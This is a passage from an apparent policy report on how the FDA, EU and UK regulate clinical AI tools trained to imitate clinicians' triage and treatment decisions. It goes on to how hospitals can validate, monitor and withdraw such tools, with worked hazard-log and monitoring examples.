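| Not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Fails | Probably meets it | Meets it |
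| Display, analyze or print medical information | Fails | Probably meets it | Probably meets it |
| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional, without directing care | Fails | Fails | Meets it |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | Fails | Fails | Depends on what it shows |

The vasopressor clone fails the first criterion because its input, a day of blood pressures, counts as a pattern. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. A single blood pressure taken at a clinic visit generally doesn't count, but hourly readings do. FDA's examples of devices include software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings from the patient's record to warn of deterioration, and software that estimates the size of a heart attack from several troponin results over 24 hours. The developer could give the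 clone only the latest reading, but then it couldn't use the trend that doctors respond to. The triage clone uses one set of vital signs, so it probably passes.

The agency acknowledges that the boundary is blurred. Its examples of exempt software include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluid, although daily results are also repeated measurements. A cloned fluid policy that used daily blood tests and showed the doctor a list of options might therefore be exempt, while one that used hourly blood pressures would not.

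### One recommendation or several

Software that gives a specific treatment output or directive fails the third criterion. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated any tool with only one recommendation as a device. It now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as exempt from the device definition. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) notes that it may still be a device, which fits the guidance better. The distinction matters because the FDA can withdraw its discretion more easily than Congress can change the definition.

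Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". A clone's developer would have trouble showing that only one option is clinically appropriate. In the first section's example of 80 patients given fluids and 20 a vasopressor, both treatments may have been appropriate. If instead the 20 had weak hearts, each patient had only one right treatment, but the clone can't identify it. Even if 97 of 100 patients had received the same drug, this would show that doctors agreed, but not that the drug was the only appropriate option.

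A list is easier to fit into the exemption. FDA accepts prioritized lists of treatment options, including, in one example, options for a patient's type of arthritis. Matsson and colleagues' list comes close to that example if it keeps two or three treatments. If it keeps only the most common treatment, it becomes a single recommendation and probably loses the exemption, unless no other drug would be appropriate.

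A triage level is always a single output. The agency would use its discretion for software that recommends a single care pathway, such as physiotherapy or referral to a surgeon, for patients with chronic low back pain. It would not do so for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency, where the patient may need immediate treatment. It also regards software that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major center as a device. A triage clone handles patients of all these kinds, and its purpose is to identify the urgent ones.

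### Urgent decisions

Both clones also fail the fourth criterion because they advise on urgent decisions. FDA reasons that a professional with a critical, time-sensitive task will probably lack time to review the basis for a recommendation. It links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which it says gets stronger when there is no time to consider other information. A doctor with this bias may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because no advice appeared.

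The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth, as Cooley noted, although early accounts by Sheppard Mullin and Arnold & Porter reported that the agency had removed it. National Law Review found that the January 6 text still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The January 29 correction deleted such references from two pages, but the agency still describes several urgent tools, including sepsis alarms, as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". The result for a developer is much the same, and Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

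Covington also notes that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is a device, while software that predicts such events over a longer period may qualify for enforcement discretion. But a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements also counts as time-critical, so the limit may be longer than a day.

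Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace article from 2004. That is weak support, but more recent experiments with doctors, described in the previous section, support the same concern. A stronger objection is that a doctor with little time may also make a worse decision without the tool. This is a reason to test the tool before doctors use it, and device regulation is the usual way to require such testing.

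### Is "clinicians usually did this" a basis for a decision?

For slower decisions, the fourth criterion depends on what the tool shows the doctor. Suppose a rheumatologist sees that, of 100 recorded patients like hers, 62 stayed on their current drug, 23 changed to drug B and 15 to drug C. She has time to consider these numbers, and a count is easier to understand than most algorithms. The guidance does not rule out machine learning. According to Arnold & Porter, the test is whether the professional can understand the basis for the recommendation, whatever technique produced it.

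FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose and users, its inputs, and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that they show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing inputs. For example, one tool that lists follow-up options after a mammogram learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites. It falls short of these recommendations and is still a device because it does not show which inputs it uses, how the cases were spread across sites and patient groups, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

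A careful developer of a clone could supply all of this. The decision trees of Matsson and colleagues are readable, so a doctor could follow the branch that led to a recommendation. But she would still not know why 62 patients stayed on their drug. In the agency's model examples, treatment lists are based on practice guidelines backed by studies or on reported outcomes from clinical studies. A doctor who doubts the advice can look up whether a trial was randomized and how its patients fared. With a clone, she can check that the count is right but has no trial to read. If the patients who stayed were doing well in ways that the record omits, she could not learn that from the screen.

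"Clinicians usually did this" can be a reviewable basis for describing common practice, but it is a poor basis for saying what a particular patient needs. The guidance does not settle whether a basis for describing common practice is enough for the exemption. A developer relying on the exemption could clarify the difference by labelling the list as past practice and stating what the data lack, such as pain that patients did not report. Because exempt software needs no FDA review, the developer would be the first to judge whether these explanations were adequate.

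### What an American device must show

If a clone is a device, it can reach the market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, in which the agency also sets conditions for later products of the same type. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires valid scientific evidence that they are safe and effective. The decision support guidance does not specify which route a given product must take.

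The route matters because later developers can compare their products with earlier ones. If the FDA authorized the first vasopressor clone mainly because it agreed with clinicians, a second developer might only need to show that its clone agreed equally well. Neither comparison would have included patient outcomes. If the first clone had been tested in a randomized trial, the agency would have a reason to ask for more evidence from the second developer.

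Until January 2026, the FDA guidance *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation* called for three kinds of evidence: that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. High agreement with clinicians on held-out records is mainly evidence of the second kind.

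The agency withdrew that document on January 7. Sheppard Mullin reports the withdrawal without naming a replacement, and the decision support guidance issued three weeks later still refers readers to the withdrawn document. The legal requirements for devices did not change, but developers lost a common description of how to meet them. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said in January that he planned to eliminate at least half of the agency's software and digital health guidance. He also promised a new risk-based framework for AI, with fewer rules and more emphasis on monitoring products after sale.

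Policies cloned from clinicians need regular updates because clinical practice changes. American law lets a developer get future changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes and how the developer will make and test each one and assess the risks. An update that stays within the authorized plan does not need a new submission.

If a plan allowed the vasopressor clone to be retrained yearly on recent records, agreement with clinicians would be a bad test of each new version, because agreement also rises when clinicians simply follow the tool. A better plan would test each version on decisions clinicians made before seeing any advice, check the rare dangerous recommendations separately, and follow patients' outcomes. It would also state when a change in practice, such as a new sepsis guideline, is too large for routine retraining.

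### Risk classes in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a medical device, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. Rule 11 of the Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa by default. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

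A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so on a plain reading the vasopressor clone belongs in class III. The triage clone could also belong there, because a patient with a torn aorta can die in the waiting room. Rule 11 refers to the decisions that the software's information supports. These include the nurse's choice of the final triage level, so the nurse's involvement is a weak argument for a lower class, though the manufacturer might make it.

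A notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state, must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it is sold. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the intended use and must keep collecting it after the product goes on sale. For class III, the evidence normally includes a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people, although the Regulation allows some exceptions. Past records alone would therefore usually not be enough for the vasopressor clone, but a clinical investigation need not be a randomized trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths.

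A hospital that trains a policy to imitate its own clinicians may be able to use it under lighter rules, which the Regulation allows for devices that health institutions make and use in-house. The hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level, maintain a quality system, review experience with the device, and not transfer it to another legal entity. These rules suit a policy that depends on one hospital's care pathway, but they don't require a notified body to check whether that pathway treats patients well.

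The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. As adopted, it treats the vasopressor clone as high-risk because the clone is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. The triage clone can qualify in the same way, but the Act also lists emergency patient triage systems by name, so a triage tool can be high-risk even if its manufacturer calls it a scheduling aid. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, so neither clone has to meet them yet, although the Medical Device Regulation already applies.

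Two of the postponed duties concern failures described earlier. Human overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must reduce the risk that biased outputs become the inputs for later versions. This second duty describes the loop in which a clone learns from clinicians who followed its advice. Its wording fits continuous learning better than yearly retraining by the developer, though the loop is the same in both cases.

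### What Britain has and what it plans

Great Britain regulates devices under regulations from 2002, which derive from older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. Manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest class, can usually declare that their own products meet the rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that Britain's device regulator set up in September 2025, found that many AI products reach the market this way. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission concluded that this leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, and that some of these products may need more oversight before use. A product that needs a notified body in France might therefore face no outside assessment in England, depending on how its manufacturer describes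 its purpose.

Respondents to the Commission's research were dissatisfied for different reasons. HTN reports that 73% did not think the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 61% considered its clinical evidence requirements insufficient. But techUK, an industry body, reports in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that two thirds of industry respondents thought the framework restricted innovation. Both complaints can be justified, since a framework can let through a self-declared product with little evidence and also delay updates to a carefully tested one.

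The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. Those most relevant to a clone concern what happens after the first approval. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a release from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes staged authorizations. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and get fuller authorization after it had shown real-world safety and performance. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a product's life, a public way to look up each product's safety information, and stronger enforcement powers, which HTN reports could include fines. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists recommendations to adopt change control plans like the American ones and to use contracts that divide responsibility for risk controls between the manufacturer and the hospital.

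The supervised stage would need a clear standard for success. Even if doctors checked 300 of the vasopressor clone's recommendations and found none that were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be about 1%, and the doctors might miss dangers that depend on context they can't see. The stage would be most useful if hospitals also compared patients' outcomes with outcomes in similar units that don't use the tool.

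According to techUK, the Commission recommends escalation when a product's performance degrades, so monitoring would also need a clear standard for judging performance. For a policy that imitates clinicians, agreement with them could not be the only measure, because agreement can also fall when doctors adopt a better treatment.

The Commission was cautious about autonomy. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Core Commission 5th Public Meeting Summary Minutes* (2026) report that members discussed a theoretical model of "earned autonomy" in February. In the September release, the deputy chair said that patients want AI to support clinicians rather than replace them. Staged authorization would let more hospitals or patients use a product, but would not necessarily let it act without a clinician. This distinction matters more as developers aim for greater autonomy.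 *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), by the American health technology institute PHTI, describes four levels of autonomy in prescribing, from tools that display information to systems that act alone under defined protocols. It reports that most products on sale are still at the first two levels, assistive and semi-autonomous. The vasopressor clone is also low on that scale, because it recommends a dose and leaves the order to a doctor. The AI Clinician works in the same way, and its bedside study is still pending.

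The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, as Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) stresses that this brought no immediate legal change:

| Subject | Position after the government's response |
|---|---|
| Device law | The existing regulations still apply |
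| Change control plans | Draft guidance due by December 2026 |
| Which software counts as a device, and in which class | Consultation due by spring 2027 |
| Staged authorization | The regulator will explore it |
| Timetable for all 44 recommendations | Roadmap due by spring 2027 |

Changes to classification could loosen or tighten regulation of policies learned by imitating clinicians. The consultation will cover carve-outs for some software, a new set of classes, and a revised way of judging a product's purpose that considers its design and function as well as the manufacturer's description. A manufacturer could then no longer avoid scrutiny by calling a triage policy an administrative tool. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) notes that the government has committed to legislation as well as guidance. The regulator has also opened a third phase of AI Airlock, a program for testing AI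 devices, and the rules for them, under supervision.

### Hidden context, new hospitals and the source of the labels

None of the three systems has a rule written for cloned policies, but each touches on the problems that set them apart.

The FDA's guidance comes close to addressing hidden context. It says that a recommendation's inputs should "not omit material information" if a professional is to review it. Heart function is material to a choice between fluid and a vasopressor, and a patient's wish for comfort care is material to any treatment. Read strictly, this wording would keep most treatment clones out of the exemption. But the FDA may have meant information that the software uses and fails to disclose, or information missing from the sources it relies on, rather than facts that no hospital ever recorded. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions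 about what the data measure and to identify gaps and shortcomings in the data. A developer could meet that requirement by listing comfort care as a gap, without being able to say how many patients went untreated because they wanted comfort care.

All three systems address use in new hospitals, but they usually focus on which patients the data represent. FDA wants doctors to be able to judge whether the training data resemble their own patients, by disease, ethnicity and collection site. A clone also needs clinical practice at the new hospital to resemble practice where the data were collected, as the earlier example of hospitals A and B showed. The AI Act's wording is broader. It requires the data to reflect the geographical, behavioral and functional setting in which the system will be used, which includes rules about where staff may give a drug. The British Commission also recognized that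 AI products depend on the workflows and people around them. However, its proposal for staged authorization would begin with hospitals that can show they are ready for AI, according to HTN. Those hospitals may have more senior staff and better records than later adopters, so good results there would be weak evidence that a system will work elsewhere.

Regulators pay the least attention to the source of the training labels. The AI Act requires developers to document where their data came from and how they labelled them. It also requires them to state their assumptions, so the developer of a triage clone would have to say whether a recorded level represents the patient's urgency or only the nurse's opinion of it. The American guidance asks for a description of the data and of the studies that tested the algorithm. That description could include the labels, but the guidance does not single them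 out. In Britain, Burges Salmon's list of topics for further guidance includes representative data, health inequalities and human factors, but not how developers obtain their labels. A triage clone could therefore come with balanced data from many hospitals and an accurate account of its performance, and still repeat the under-triage in the nurses' levels, unless an assessor asked what those levels had been checked against.

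## What hospitals require before and after use

A regulator's authorization lets a maker sell a product for a stated purpose, but a hospital still has to find out whether the product is safe on its own wards. Suppose a maker tested the vasopressor clone at ten large hospitals where intensive care doctors stay on site all night, and a small hospital with one junior doctor at night then buys it. Advice to give fluid and check the patient again in an hour would be reasonable at the large hospitals, but dangerous at the small one if nobody can come back to check.

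In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, jointly issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. The two groups note that hospitals often buy tools that no outside party has consistently reviewed in the local setting, and that fitting even an FDA-approved product into existing work can cause errors.

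They recommend a formal governance structure for the tools a hospital buys or builds, led by someone with technical expertise and reporting regularly to the hospital's board. They do not specify who gives final approval. American hospitals usually divide responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. In ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a brief from the federal health technology office, three quarters of hospitals reported that several entities were accountable for it. English hospitals have clinical safety officers, clinicians trained in risk management who oversee this work.

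Whatever the structure, one named person should be able to refuse the tool or switch it off. Clinicians from the unit that will use a tool trained to imitate clinicians should also take part in approving it, because they know the local care pathway. If the tool learned from those same clinicians, the hospital also needs an outside reviewer, because the unit's bad habits will look normal to its own staff.

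### Duties and advice

England has two safety standards for health software, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains their legal position. In the United States, the main texts are the Joint Commission guidance and a federal decision-support rule that the government has just cut back.

| Text | Whom it addresses | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
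| DCB0129, version 4.2 (2018) | Makers of health software | Health and care bodies must "have regard to" it |
| DCB0160, version 3.2 (2018) | Care organizations that deploy the software | Health and care bodies must "have regard to" it |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | American healthcare organizations | Advice |
| Federal disclosure rule for predictive decision support | Developers of certified health record software | Duty that ends on December 28, 2026 |

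To "have regard to" a standard, an organization must take it into account and have a good reason for departing from it. Parliament has since created powers to set standards that organizations must comply with, in force since July 2025, and to extend the duty to IT suppliers, in force since February 2026. Neither change makes the 2018 versions binding, although NHS England says future revisions are likely to use the new powers. A consultation on both standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

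Official advice to adopters is more direct than the law. The NHS tells them to check that the developer complies with DCB0129, to carry out their own clinical risk assessment, and not to adopt a product that fails the standards. A product that meets the standards can still raise questions they do not cover well. All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 named AI governance as a critical gap, and participants also wanted stronger monitoring after a product goes into use.

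The American guidance is non-binding, as lawyers at Fenwick note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues). The Joint Commission plans playbooks and a voluntary certification program.

According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the federal disclosure rule required developers to give detailed information about a predictive tool, often called a model card, when they supplied the tool as part of certified health record software. The rule did not entitle a hospital to a model card if it bought a policy learned by imitating clinicians separately from another company.

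On October 28, 2026, the federal health technology office, now called ONC, published its final HTI-5 rule. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes the model card requirements and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a weak argument for dropping it, because the people most likely to need a model card are those deciding whether to buy the tool, not the clinicians using it.

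The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave providers to vet AI themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule. For now, developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, and a hospital that wants a model card should require one in its contract.

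### From intended use to withdrawal

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, divides the evaluation of health AI into four phases in a framework from ITU (2023): purpose and suitability, algorithmic validation, clinical validation and ongoing monitoring. A hospital that buys a cloned policy can break these into seven steps, each with its own reason to stop:

| Step | What to ask about a cloned policy | Result that should stop the process |
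|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Would more of the usual practice help these patients? | The hospital wants to correct a habit that the clone has learned |
| Obtain the training history | Whose decisions did it copy, when, and under what local rules? | The maker can't say, or those clinicians lacked a treatment that is standard here |
| Validate on local records | Is it right for patients whose wishes and circumstances are known? | It withholds treatment from patients who wanted it |
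| Run silently | Does it have the information it needs when staff decide? | Its advice depends on results that arrive too late |
| Start limited use | Do clinicians reject its bad advice? | They follow advice that reviewers judge dangerous |
| Monitor | Are patients doing at least as well as before? | Missed emergencies rise, or a safety control fails |
| Prepare for withdrawal | Can the unit work safely without it today? | Nobody on duty can switch it off |

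The training history is often hard to get. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals often can't see everything inside a product, because suppliers use subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source components. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest asking vendors how they tested the tool and evaluated bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that represents the local setting. A vendor could answer these questions well without revealing that many patients in the training data were on comfort care. A hospital buying a clone should therefore also ask how the developer identified such patients, and whether an earlier tool had influenced the recorded decisions. The hospital should also be wary of tuning, because it may only teach the clone local habits.

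Local validation should concentrate on patients whose wishes are known. In the invented comfort-care example, a local team could read the notes of the 100 patients with very high lactate and set aside the 70 on comfort care. The clone's agreement with clinicians would then fall from 71 of the 100 patients to one of the remaining 30. A team can manage 100 sets of notes, even if nobody could read them for every patient in the training data. The team should also review cases where the clone and the clinicians agreed, since those include the mistakes they share.

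Silent running can reveal timing faults that don't show up in old records. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 02:00, the doctor decides on treatment at 02:20, and the laboratory reports the lactate at 02:45. If the record stores the result under 02:00, a test on past records gives the clone a result the doctor didn't have. During silent running, the hospital can save the clone's advice at 02:20 and compare it with its advice from the completed record. If the two often differ, the earlier validation was too favorable.

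A hospital planning limited use has to choose which patients to start with. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and critical care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. About 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable ward patients, 47% for deteriorating patients, and 44% for the critically ill. The researchers suggest testing a phased introduction that begins with less severely ill patients.

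Starting with stable patients limits the harm from early mistakes, but the survey measured clinicians' opinions, not whether the advice was right. The participants were volunteers from one health system, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in their clinical work. Good results in stable patients would be little evidence of how a clone treats the critically ill, so each extension to sicker patients needs its own validation.

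Ten of the 11 clinicians whom Darla and colleagues interviewed preferred opt-in alerts to opt-out ones. Opt-in alerts also suit a policy that imitates clinicians, because an opt-out design makes the usual treatment the default and puts more of the policy's choices into the records. During limited use, clinicians could also write down their plans for a sample of patients before seeing the advice. Reviewers could then see which plans the advice changed and whether it improved them.

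Before a tool goes live, the hospital should plan how to withdraw it. If the hospital adopts a guideline for earlier vasopressors, it should that same day suspend any treatment tool trained on older practice. A triage tool may be harder to remove because nurses who joined after its introduction may never have triaged without it. The department should therefore hold regular sessions with the tool switched off.

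### The safety case and the hazard log

A hazard log is a working list of the ways a system could harm patients. For each hazard, it gives the cause, the possible effect on the patient, the controls that reduce the risk, the evidence that those controls work, and the remaining risk, which staff usually rate by severity and likelihood. It also names a person responsible for each open item.

The clinical safety case is an argument, drawing on the log, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It describes the software, its users and the care pathway, explains how the team looked for hazards, presents the evidence for the main controls, and lists unsolved problems and conditions of use. The argument must be reviewed again for a new version of the clone or for its use on another ward. RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, includes decision support in its safety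 cases where appropriate.

Here is a sample log entry for the vasopressor clone, with invented test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends withholding treatment because similar past patients were on comfort care |
| Cause | The training records did not identify comfort-care patients, whom clinicians had deliberately left without a vasopressor |
| Effect | A doctor delays or omits the drug for a patient who wants full treatment, which may lead to organ damage or death |
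| Controls | The maker reviews the notes, removes comfort-care patients and retrains the clone. If the mean pressure is below 55, the tool never advises withholding treatment and asks for a senior review |
| Evidence | In 300 local decisions about patients who wanted and needed treatment, the retrained clone withheld it four times. The pressure rule blocked three of the four |
| Remaining risk | One wrong recommendation in 300 (95% interval up to about 1.8%), with possible death. Accepted for three months of supervised use by senior doctors, and not for wider use |

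The entry leaves out two controls that may seem obvious. One is asking the doctor to confirm that the patient wants full treatment, which would not help because every patient this hazard endangers would pass the check. The other is relying on the doctor to overrule the tool. This is a safeguard, but the simulation with intensive care physicians showed its limits, so it should not be the main one.

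The evidence must also address the specific hazard. The test on local patients with known wishes does this by directly measuring whether the policy makes the dangerous recommendation. High overall agreement would not be enough, nor would removing the comfort-care patients identified in the notes.

### How long a doubling could go unnoticed

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about care. They also recommend an agreed way for vendors to announce updates, so that staff know when an extra check is due. Even frequent checks may be slow to reveal a rare failure.

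Suppose an emergency department has 2,000 triage visits a month, of which 1%, or 20, are true emergencies. If nurses using the triage clone under-triage 10% of these patients, an average of two emergencies a month go to the waiting room. If an update doubles that rate, the average rises to four. But a single month with four would be weak evidence that the rate had risen, because chance alone produces four or more in about one month in seven when the average is two.

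The hospital might therefore investigate only when at least six patients are under-triaged in a month. That threshold would give a false alarm about once every five years. After the doubling, however, each month has only a 21% chance of reaching six, so an alarm would take nearly five months on average. In that time, about nine more patients would be under-triaged than at the rate before the update.

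Other ways of counting give different delays. These figures assume that cases occur independently (a Poisson distribution) and that the doubling starts at the beginning of a counting period:

| What the hospital counts | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Doubling unnoticed after 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, each month | 6 | One in 5 years | 48% | 23% |
| Half the cases, each month | 4 | One in 4 years | 63% | 40% |
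| Every case, each quarter | 11 | One in 6 years | 35% | 12% |
| Every case at five similar hospitals, each month | 18 | One in 6 years | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Most hospitals' experience is probably closer to the second row than the first, because missed emergencies go unnoticed unless staff look for them. That would mean reviewing every patient at level 3 or below who later died, entered intensive care or needed urgent treatment. The review would still miss someone who went home and died elsewhere.

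Pooling works well if a faulty update reaches all five hospitals. If the cause is local, such as a broken link to one hospital's blood pressure monitors, data from the other four would make the problem harder to detect. The confidential reporting system that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend could help hospitals learn from one another's incidents, but hospitals can't calculate the rates in this table from voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

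Measuring how often nurses agree with the tool would not help detect the doubling. The doubling affects two more patients among 2,000, so agreement could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it would not fall at all if nurses accepted the wrong triage levels.

A faster check is to keep a fixed set of, say, 200 past emergencies and run every new version of the software on it before release. If the old version under-triages 20 of them and the new one 40, the hospital can reject the update the same day. This check catches changes in the software but not changes in patients or staff, so the hospital still needs the monthly or quarterly counts.

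### How many hospitals test their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report some testing. The ASTP brief found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% evaluated it after introducing it.

A study in *Health Affairs* used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to measure specifically how many hospitals tested predictive models on their own data. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those hospitals evaluated them locally for accuracy, according to MedTech Dive. Only 44% evaluated them locally for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The higher figures for 2024 may reflect progress, but they may also include evaluations that did not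 use local data.

Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and the figures reveal little about the quality of the tests. ASTP also found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models, so a hospital that checked one model in ten could count as testing for bias. Many of the models predict risks or help with billing and scheduling. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) notes that relatively few hospitals use predictive AI for treatment recommendations. The surveys therefore show how common testing is in general, but not whether anyone has tested a cloned treatment policy in the ways described above.

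Demand for such checks is also growing. A survey conducted in 2025 found that US hospitals had adopted generative AI more widely than predictive AI (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The same governance staff may now have to review both kinds of tool.

### Can small hospitals afford it?

Small hospitals object that they have neither the money nor the staff for this work. Half of critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. In February 2026, the American Hospital Association told the government that Medicare payments do not fully cover the costs of AI, including clinicians' time for validation, maintenance and data storage, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*.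 The end of the federal disclosure rule could add to these costs, and ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology rather than lower their prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

Money would not solve the whole problem, because small hospitals also have few cases. At the same rates as before, a department with 200 triage visits a month would see about 24 emergencies a year and under-triage two or three of them. If the under-triage rate doubled, there would be two or three more such errors a year, too few to distinguish reliably from chance using yearly counts.

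The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest matching the effort to the risk, using existing quality and patient safety teams, and contracting with vendors or other outside bodies for monitoring. This is sensible for a scheduling tool, but a vendor monitoring its own triage or treatment clone has a reason to explain away bad results, so the contract should give the hospital the underlying data and the right to an independent review.

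Sharing the work is more promising. Hospitals in a region could employ one safety officer, keep one hazard log with local additions, test every update on the same set of past emergencies, and pool their counts of missed cases. Each hospital would still have to compare its own care pathway with the one the clone learned, but a few experienced nurses and doctors could do much of that in a series of meetings. The American Hospital Association has also asked for risk-based monitoring standards for AI devices, which could save each hospital from writing its own.

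Some hospitals won't even have a group to join. They could still use predictive tools for scheduling, where a mistake wastes time, and wait to adopt a policy that imitates clinicians' triage or vasopressor decisions until someone else can share the monitoring.
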